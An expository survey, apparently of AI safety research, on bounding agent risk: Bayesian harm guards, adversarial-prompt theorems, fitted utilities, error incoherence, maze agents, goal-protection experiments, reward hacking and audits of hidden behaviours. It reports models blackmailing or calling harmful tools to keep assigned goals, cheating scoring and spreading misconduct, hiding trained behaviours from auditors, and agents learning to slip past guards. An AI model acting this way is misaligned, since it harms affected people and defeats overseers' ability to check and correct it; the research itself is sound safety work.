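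The guarantee rests on a fact about Bayesian updating. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but it rarely loses very much. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, however long the guard runs. Let $w^*$ be that prior weight. If $\alpha<\delta w^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays among those the guard consults, and at every step

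$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I_\alpha}P_i(\text{harm}),$$

where $I_\alpha$ is the set of theories that the guard kept. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own actions change what happens next. If they are independent samples from a fixed process, the true theory eventually dominates, and the guard can use a single theory, the one with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. That version holds only after some number of observations, which the theorem doesn't specify.

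The bound holds only if the true theory is on the list with more than zero weight. To choose $\alpha$, the engineer also needs a minimum for that weight. For 1,024 equally weighted theories and 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005. If the true theory takes a 100-bit program to write down and the prior halves with each bit, $\alpha$ has to be below $4\times10^{-32}$. The guard could then dismiss hardly any theories, and at least one of those left would almost always predict disaster.

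Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level. With a very small $\alpha$, the guard rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guard rarely intervened, explosions were common, and the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%. The list of theories included the true one by construction and was short enough for a computer to go through in full, but neither would be the case for an agent working in a company.

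Harm also has to show up in the data. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the guard can't learn from observations which theory describes harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, it will probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard could block even the first attempt to tamper.

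The paper lists further open problems, including how to express harm in ordinary language and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities. These errors matter a great deal for agents trained on outcomes. If training rewards actions that get past the guard, the agent may learn to choose those whose danger the network underestimates, an example of Goodhart's law. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) identifies another limit on outside checks. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can respond to harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof concerns specially constructed models and filters that read prompts, so a guard that examines proposed actions might still catch any harmful ones that result.

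### Prompts that bring back rare behaviour

Bounds based on a trusted model are multiples of that model's own risk, which depends on the text in its context. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a suitable prompt can make a model's rare bad behaviour common.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight $w$, and a well-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the weights of the guard's theories. If each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad component by $b$ nats on average, the odds in its favour after $n$ sentences are roughly

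$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{bn}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million and $b=1$, 14 sentences bring the odds to about even, and 20 bring the bad component's share to 99.8%. If training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only about seven more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that reduces a behaviour without eliminating it can't protect against adversarial prompts. With some further assumptions, they extend the result to models that start with protective instructions and to attacks spread over a conversation. They also show that picking the best-behaved of several responses doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

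The strong assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. One can write any model as a mixture of better and worse components, but an actual model may stop shifting towards the worse one after a few sentences, and it can read only a limited amount of text. Wolf and colleagues did find support in experiments with the LLaMA models, where prompts built according to the theory made the models misbehave and moved their output closer to that of a badly behaved version.

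The theorem also doesn't establish how often anyone will write such a prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that there are infinitely many harmful prompts, partly because one can always lengthen a known one with an irrelevant sentence, but this doesn't show how common they are in use either. They may be very rare for a chatbot with well-meaning users. But an agent reads web pages, emails and code from strangers, any of whom might be trying to steer it, so its developers can't estimate the risk from ordinary requests alone.

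An engineer could therefore use a quantilizer's bound for such an agent only if the base model's risk were one in a billion even after the model had read the worst text an attacker might supply. A sound sandbox, like the one that confined the developer's agent to a single file, requires no such estimate because it blocks other changes regardless of what the agent has read.

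## Experiments on whether models have consistent preferences that guide their actions

An agent that answers customers or runs a company's servers cannot do its job inside a sandbox, so its developers would gain a lot from knowing what it is trying to bring about. Researchers have tested whether an agent's choices stay much the same when someone rewords the question, and whether those choices carry over into its actions. Both should be true if the agent has an objective that an engineer could analyse.

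### Fitting a utility function to choices

The implied reward that theorists calculate from a tuned model ranks responses to a prompt, not states of the world. To test preferences between states, experimenters describe two of them in the prompt and ask the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeat this with many pairs and then look for a utility function, a rule that gives each state a number so that the model chooses the state with the higher number.

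Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the usual method, called a Thurstonian model, treats each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

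Suppose the outcomes are that global poverty falls, that the model receives a kayak, and that it receives ten dollars. Two models might choose as follows:

| Comparison | Consistent model | Cyclic model |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty over a kayak | 84% | 84% |
| A kayak over ten dollars | 84% | 84% |
| Less poverty over ten dollars | 98% | 16% |

Utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of one half, fit the consistent model exactly. No utilities fit the cyclic model, because less poverty would have to rank above the kayak, the kayak above the money, and the money above less poverty. Any ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. If the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50% for every comparison. An engineer couldn't say which outcome such a system would work towards, because for each one, the system usually prefers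 another.

Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three comparisons are cycles, so if a coin flip settled each comparison, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic.

### Utilities that grow more coherent with capability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They generally asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders. They measured the fit by how often the model had favoured the option with the higher fitted utility in comparisons left out of the fitting. This accuracy rose steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while cycles became rarer. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic.

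The more capable models also came closer to the textbook picture of a rational agent. They valued a gamble at roughly the average utility of its possible results. In 20 small scenarios, they valued intermediate states, such as working hard, by the results they were likely to lead to, such as a promotion. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

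If these utilities governed behaviour, an engineer could use them to answer some of the questions that the implied reward leaves open, such as whether an agent prefers keeping its present values to letting its developers change them. Mazeika and colleagues investigated this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. For larger models, these futures tended to have lower utility when the reversal was more severe. The researchers note that this doesn't show that present-day models actively resist such changes.

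However, a model that knows a great deal about what people value could give coherent answers by describing a sensible person's ranking instead of its own, and larger models know more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text explains why the utilities of capable models resemble one another. They also told a model to answer as particular politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The same weights can therefore produce very different utility functions under different prompts. An engineer who fitted a utility function to a model under one set of instructions would have to check whether it still held under the instructions the agent receives in use.

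The researchers also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger language model play six people for each question, with profiles drawn from the American census, and vote as each person between the two outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome as often as the simulated citizens did. A second term in the loss penalized changes to its internal activations. On questions held back from training, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

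This is good evidence that training can change answers to forced choices, though the held-back questions paired outcomes from the same pool of 373 as the training questions. It is much weaker evidence that training can control an objective. In open questions, the small model picked its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, so most of its free choices did not follow the fitted function in either case.

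### What changes when the question changes

A model forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, and it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, and the car when they lowered it to 1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". In support, they show that utilities fit the model's choices much better when they average the two orders, which counts a constant "A" as an even split.

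A model with a slight preference and a stronger tendency to answer "A" would give the same answers. Averaging over both orders removes this tendency from the measurement, but an agent at work usually sees its options once, in one order. In close decisions, the order in which a program lists the options could therefore affect the agent's choice more than its utilities do.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time for effects of this kind. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the written option. These changes don't alter what a question means, but they often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

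A simulated hiring task showed similar instability. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated the two versions. Asking the models to give a reason before rating changed the results significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions and produced the largest shift in the study. Telling the model that it was a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed the results on three of the six. This result is less troubling, since an applicant and a manager could reasonably disagree about a letter.

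An engineer would also like to infer unmeasured preferences from measured ones. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their positions on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the groups using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance on both the human survey data and the models' answers. A stable preference on one issue may therefore be a poor predictor of preferences on other issues.

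Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge to *Utility Engineering* concerns its best-known result, the exchange rates it calculated between lives. The paper reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again favoured some nationalities over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

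The way the exchange rates are calculated explains part of the contrast. For each country, the method fits the curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives. If two countries have the same slope $a$, one life in the country with the higher $b$ is worth

$$N=e^{(b_{\text{high}}-b_{\text{low}})/a}$$

lives in the other. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and the difference in utility between the countries is 0.69. The rate is then ten to one. But if the two variances add up to 1, a difference of 0.69 means only that the model picks the favoured country 75% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. Half that difference would bring the rate down to about three to one. The exponential can turn a modest lean in forced choices into what looks like a shocking valuation.

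Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, and that preferences may be stable in some narrow settings. The neutral answers also don't prove that the lean is harmless. A model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer, yet still favor some people when its task as an agent forces it to allocate a scarce resource. A useful test would offer the neutral option in a choice between one Japanese life and ten American ones, where a model that valued everyone equally should save the ten.

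To check whether wording affected their results in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and inserted the questions into long software-repair logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. This is compatible with the instability that Khan and colleagues found, because a correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them. Rewording is unlikely to make a model prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak, but it can easily reverse a close choice. Fitted utilities therefore give an engineer a rough ranking of very good and very bad outcomes. They are least reliable for close choices, where she most needs a measurement because common sense doesn't predict the answer.

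### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

Even a perfectly stable preference ranking would be of little use to an engineer if it affected only the model's answers to questions about rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between policies and its choices about whose lives to save, which covered people of different nationalities and religions and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

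Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promises.

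For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt in the same tasks. These are the average shares of comparisons won, without ties:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" role | "Skilled" role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
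| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Larger gaps in utility had no more effect than smaller ones, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change this. A plain appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had not already been doing their best.

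The experiment can't fully determine whether the models' preferences failed to motivate them or the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The result for harmful outcomes is evidence that they did believe, because it shows that a promised consequence can affect the work. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, so the models may have reacted to objectionable text without believing that anyone would fund the causes.

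Measuring how hard a model tries may also be a poor way to test whether its preferences guide its actions. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A preference could therefore make no difference to how well an agent writes and still affect its choices between options, which an agent that allocates a budget makes constantly.

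Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences work as incentives. They caution that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models, and that preferences might still guide behaviour in settings they did not try. The confidence interval also allows for an effect of up to about four percentage points. An effect that small would hardly matter for the quality of essays, but an average over essays can't rule out a rare, consequential action. Even if the agent in the broken-dates example always said it preferred correct code to passing tests, the developer would still have to check what it did with the test that requires 31 April.

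### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also study how models fail, rather than what they prefer. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction, whereas an agent without a stable goal might go wrong differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures these two patterns by splitting a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average when it repeats the same task.

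For coding, they score each unit test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the error is the squared distance from 1. If an agent passes a test in a share $p$ of its attempts, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Two hypothetical agents each fail a tenth of the developer's tests. The first treats 1900 as a leap year, so it always fails the same tenth of the tests and passes the rest, and all of its error is bias. The second fails each test on a random tenth of its attempts. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so 90% of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that is variance error-incoherence. If every test counts equally, it is also the probability that an agent which has just failed a test would pass it on a fresh attempt.

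They sampled at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave in risky situations. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on KL divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

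In every setting, errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent, even though they succeeded about as often.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on question difficulty. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up a constant or growing share of the error as model size increased, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

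The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program with an explicit objective, which was to move step by step towards the minimum of a known function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They apparently learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. So an engineer who knew a network's objective exactly would still need a separate estimate of how well the network carried it out.

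Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They write in a blog post on the work that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder.

### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that *The Hot Mess of AI* gives "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning and then relies on the everyday one. He also considers the abstract misleading where it mentions the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. A commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors agrees that some of the writing overstates the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A revised version of the paper uses "error-incoherence",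 but the abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence".

The objection about meaning is right. The imaginary agent with the false belief about 1900 has no wrong goal, yet all of its error is bias. An agent that wanted to sabotage the developer's program might do so in only one attempt out of 20, chosen at random, to avoid suspicion. If it completed the task correctly in all the others, 95% of its error would be variance. The measure describes how outcomes are spread over repeated attempts, and both goals and honest mistakes can produce mostly bias or mostly variance.

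The share can also rise because a model has improved, so an engineer would want to know the bias itself. An agent that fails each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%. If it instead fails each test a tenth of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 90%, although its squared bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

One critic put a similar point to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, by imagining a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Variance would make up more than 99% of its error, and the critic asked whether that should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this did seem a much better position to be in, and that he expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He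 has a point about the example, but only because the bias itself is small, not because it is a small share of the error. Even an average bias of one in a million could include a rare, deliberate catastrophe.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, because the main one sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, errors became slightly more consistent for all except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning probably doesn't cause the inconsistency by itself.

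### What each kind of failure means for a bound

Engineers' methods for unreliable parts also work on inconsistent failures. If the second agent's failures are independent, the developer can have it write three versions of the function and use the majority answer, which reduces the failure rate on each test from 10% to 2.8%. Voting would not help the first agent, which would treat 1900 as a leap year in all three versions. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change.

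Averaging requires attempts that don't affect each other, and Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be irreversible. If an agent deletes a database, for example, the developer can't discard that attempt as she could an extra version of a function. She can still estimate the expected damage from such actions by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the damage per failure, provided that her tests resemble the agent's actual work.

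A consistent wrong goal undermines that estimate. An agent might write careful code when it expects someone to read it and cut corners otherwise. If the developer reads everything it writes during testing, and the agent can tell, she may measure a failure rate of zero, and more tests of the same kind will only make her more confident in the wrong number. She would do better to analyse the agent as she would a chess opponent, by asking which options it has, what it could gain from each, and which of them she can take away. Knowing its goal would make this list much shorter. If she doesn't know the goal, she has to assume that the agent might use any option it has.

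*The Hot Mess of AI* offers little evidence on which case is more likely when training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that a badly specified objective would make bias dominate as models improve. Researchers can't tell which goal an agent is pursuing from its work on an easy bug or a science question with one correct answer, so they have to build tasks that reward the wrong goal.

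## Experiments on what agents pursue and whether outsiders can find it out

Mazes are convenient for testing whether an agent acts towards a particular state of its environment, because a computer can work out the best move from every square. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn as text. They showed the model the whole maze and instructed it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to dense corridors.

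The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest corridors. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the agent heads for the goal square rather than tending to move right.

The distance to the goal square is an objective function over world states, just as the gap between a tank's actual and desired water levels is, and it predicts most of this agent's moves. But the agent was pursuing a goal assigned in its prompt, which an engineer can read, and a different prompt would have sent it somewhere else.

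The agent also sometimes picked up keys it didn't need and hadn't been asked to collect. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Across all runs in these mazes, it reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key.

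Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt explained what the key and door symbols meant, so the agent may also have taken the key as a precaution. In either case, an engineer who predicted its route from the assigned goal alone would sometimes have been wrong.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but was much less accurate about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been optimal in the maze the probe decoded. Some would match by chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good where no walls are in the way. Still, an inaccurate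 internal map probably explains part of the agent's errors, so knowing its goal would not be enough to predict where it goes.

### Fitting values to an agent's moves

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to recover the agent's values from its behaviour. They used the same model in a single 9 by 9 maze with a key and a door, which has 142 possible states. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning gives each state a value $g$ and predicts the probability of a move $a$ as

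$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{g(s_{a'})}},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that the move leads to. If the predictions were good, $g$ would be what the engineer is missing, a numerical score for states of the world.

The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the moves left out of the fitting. When the model had to move before doing any reasoning, they predicted 29.2%, barely better than guessing among four moves. The same method recovered much more structure from a perfect planner's moves, so the maze itself did not limit the results.

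The assigned goal appears to be a better guide to the agent's moves. At points throughout its reasoning, the agent favoured an optimal move 76.7% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because several moves can be optimal at once and the agent could still change its mind. But someone who read the instructions would probably have predicted this agent better than someone who fitted values to its moves.

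The agent did not always act on correct information. In three of its failures, the model had chosen to walk in a direction that it correctly answered was blocked by a wall. Okcu and colleagues also used the fitted values and the agent's decoded beliefs about its position to measure how much value each move gave up compared with the best available move. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, although the probe could then locate the agent less precisely. The agent therefore acted more consistently after reasoning, but apparently not because it had a more precise picture of the maze.

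The agent's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with part of its reasoning from another decision, the model gave 60–67% probability to the move from the other decision and 13–17% to its original one. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct changed the move in every case where the model had given its eventual move less than a 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Nudging the model's activations towards a target move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than nudging them in a random direction.

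An engineer therefore can't treat values fitted to past moves as a fixed property of the agent, because one sentence in its reasoning may change the next move. Reading the reasoning doesn't necessarily give her early warning either, because where the model stated its choice, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before the statement.

### When keeping a goal requires doing harm

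In the maze, the goals never conflicted with anything else, and walking into a wall harmed nobody. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined what a model does when it can keep its assigned goal only by causing harm. They followed up on earlier experiments in which, for example, a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts and gave them to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model.

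They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they calculated an importance $G$ for each goal and a severity $H$ for each harm. The harms and goals ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. They then tested whether these scores predicted the model's choices when a goal and a harm conflicted:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{refusal})}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G-\beta_H H.$$

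The formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts left out of the fitting, and did almost as well when the researchers left out every conflict involving a particular goal or harm. Goals alone explained 23% and harms alone 30%. The scores came from questions that never paired a goal with a harm, yet they predicted how the model would trade one against the other. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to analyse an agent's objective, although nearly half of the variation remained unexplained.

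The choices also carried over into actions. After answering with a single token that it would do harm, the model called the harmful tool 98.1% of the time, compared with 3.4% after answering that it would refuse. Zhou and Ackerman had found that models didn't write better when doing so would bring about outcomes they preferred, but here the model only had to act on an answer it had just given. Since a sentence in the reasoning can redirect an agent in a maze, the 98.1% may mostly show that the model follows the text in its context. The 3.4% is also a problem for a bound, because even a model that always chose refusal would do harm in about one case in 30.

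Jaipersaud and Creager then varied how they presented 94 of the conflicts. Adding a fictional story made the model much more likely to refuse. A conflict that led to harm half the time in its bare version would typically do so only about once in 1,900 times with the story. The order of the conflicts from most to least risky stayed largely the same, but the rates from the bare versions were useless for predicting the rates with the story. With the same stories, the model chose harm more often when it had to issue a command to a tool (73.8% of responses) than when it described its next action in a sentence (47.8%).

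The last versions put the model in a simulated mailbox, where it could read messages and act over several turns:

| What the prompt gave the agent | Runs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| The facts, and that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| The facts only | 25.4% |
| Neither, so the agent had to find the facts itself | 2.8% |

The agent did harm in 2.8% of those runs, but in 84% it neither did harm nor refused, because it never got as far as resolving the conflict. The harmful runs were therefore about 17% of those that reached a resolution. If a more capable agent resolved every conflict in the same proportions, the rate of harm would be about six times higher. This is a rough estimate, because the runs that reached a resolution may not be typical, and one of the researchers agreed with the automated judge on only 25 of the 30 runs he checked. But a developer who used the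 2.8% as a bound would be relying on the agent's failure to resolve most conflicts, and the next model may resolve more of them.

All these goals came from the prompt. The results show that an agent can do harm while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, so a developer can't rule out such harm by showing that the agent has no goals of its own.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Training can also make models misbehave in ways they were not prompted to. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task properly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on coding tasks went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment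 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

An agent that had learned only to raise its test score would have no reason to do that. The persona selection account offers an explanation, which is that rewarding cheating makes the character doing the work more likely to be dishonest. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the result directly, because its models and training environments are private.

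Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems whose scoring had three flaws. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. All four models trained this way learned to cheat under most training settings, despite the instruction. In the other version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the flaws, and the prompt didn't mention them. Two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat in this version, while two GPT-OSS models did not.

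The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The researchers averaged each model's results over six tests. Among the models trained on documents alone, the smaller Olmo model had the highest average score, 12.8%. More than four fifths of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the flaws removed. The larger Olmo model clearly behaved worse after learning to cheat than it did in the control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct.

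The documents may have caused some of the spread. Two of the models scored worse after reading them, before any reward training. Anthropic had not found this with its own model. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt that described the flaws, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misconduct score fell.

In other models, the evidence that cheating spreads to other scored tasks is stronger than the evidence that it turns into general malice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to exploit its scoring, and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of such exploits. The models showed some misaligned behaviour, but both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. In *Countdown-Code*, a study of models that solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, models learned to cheat when only 1% of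 their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Later reward training made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

In two of their runs, Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model on the same documents with the same reward function, changing only the random seed. Both models learned to cheat, but one then misbehaved in 65% of the trials on Frame Colleague and the other in 39%. An engineer who had read the entire reward function could not have predicted from it which of these agents training would produce.

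She might not find out by reading the model's reasoning either. In some runs, the larger Olmo model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat that the reasoning had not mentioned. This happened more often when the researchers used a stronger KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the cheat instead of reasoning its way to it, and that this may be why its misconduct spread less.

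### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

The experimenters in all these studies knew which goal they had assigned or which score they had used, but an outside auditor might know neither. To test how well auditors can do, researchers plant something in a model and let others search for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained an objective into a model, and separate teams looked for it by prompting the model and using tools to examine its internals.

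In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search so they could repeat it many times. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model, by one of two methods, not to admit its behaviour when asked.

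The auditor was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus edits to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
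| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the two most successful setups, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor to use. Without this help, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's internals helped somewhat with models trained on documents, but hardly at all with models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or misread.

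The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations, the tool helped only modestly, and most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers used the stronger of their two methods for training models not to confess. The 14 behaviours were the same, so the success rate depends on how a behaviour was planted as well as on the auditor's skill. Training on outcome rewards seems closer to the harder case, because the model learns from what earns a reward and nobody writes documents describing the goal it picks up.

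Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check whether an auditor finds it, and they learn most when the auditor fails. An auditor that can't find a planted behaviour that fits in a sentence can't be trusted to find an unknown one that may take longer to describe. Success is weaker evidence, because this auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

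Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent has a hidden behaviour of this kind. She runs one audit that would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. The chance that the behaviour is there is still

$$\frac{0.10\times0.42}{0.10\times0.42+0.90}\approx4.5\%.$$

Repeating the audit would be of limited help because some behaviours are consistently hard to find. Using ordinary chat, the auditor identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but one involving deference to users in only 17 of 64.

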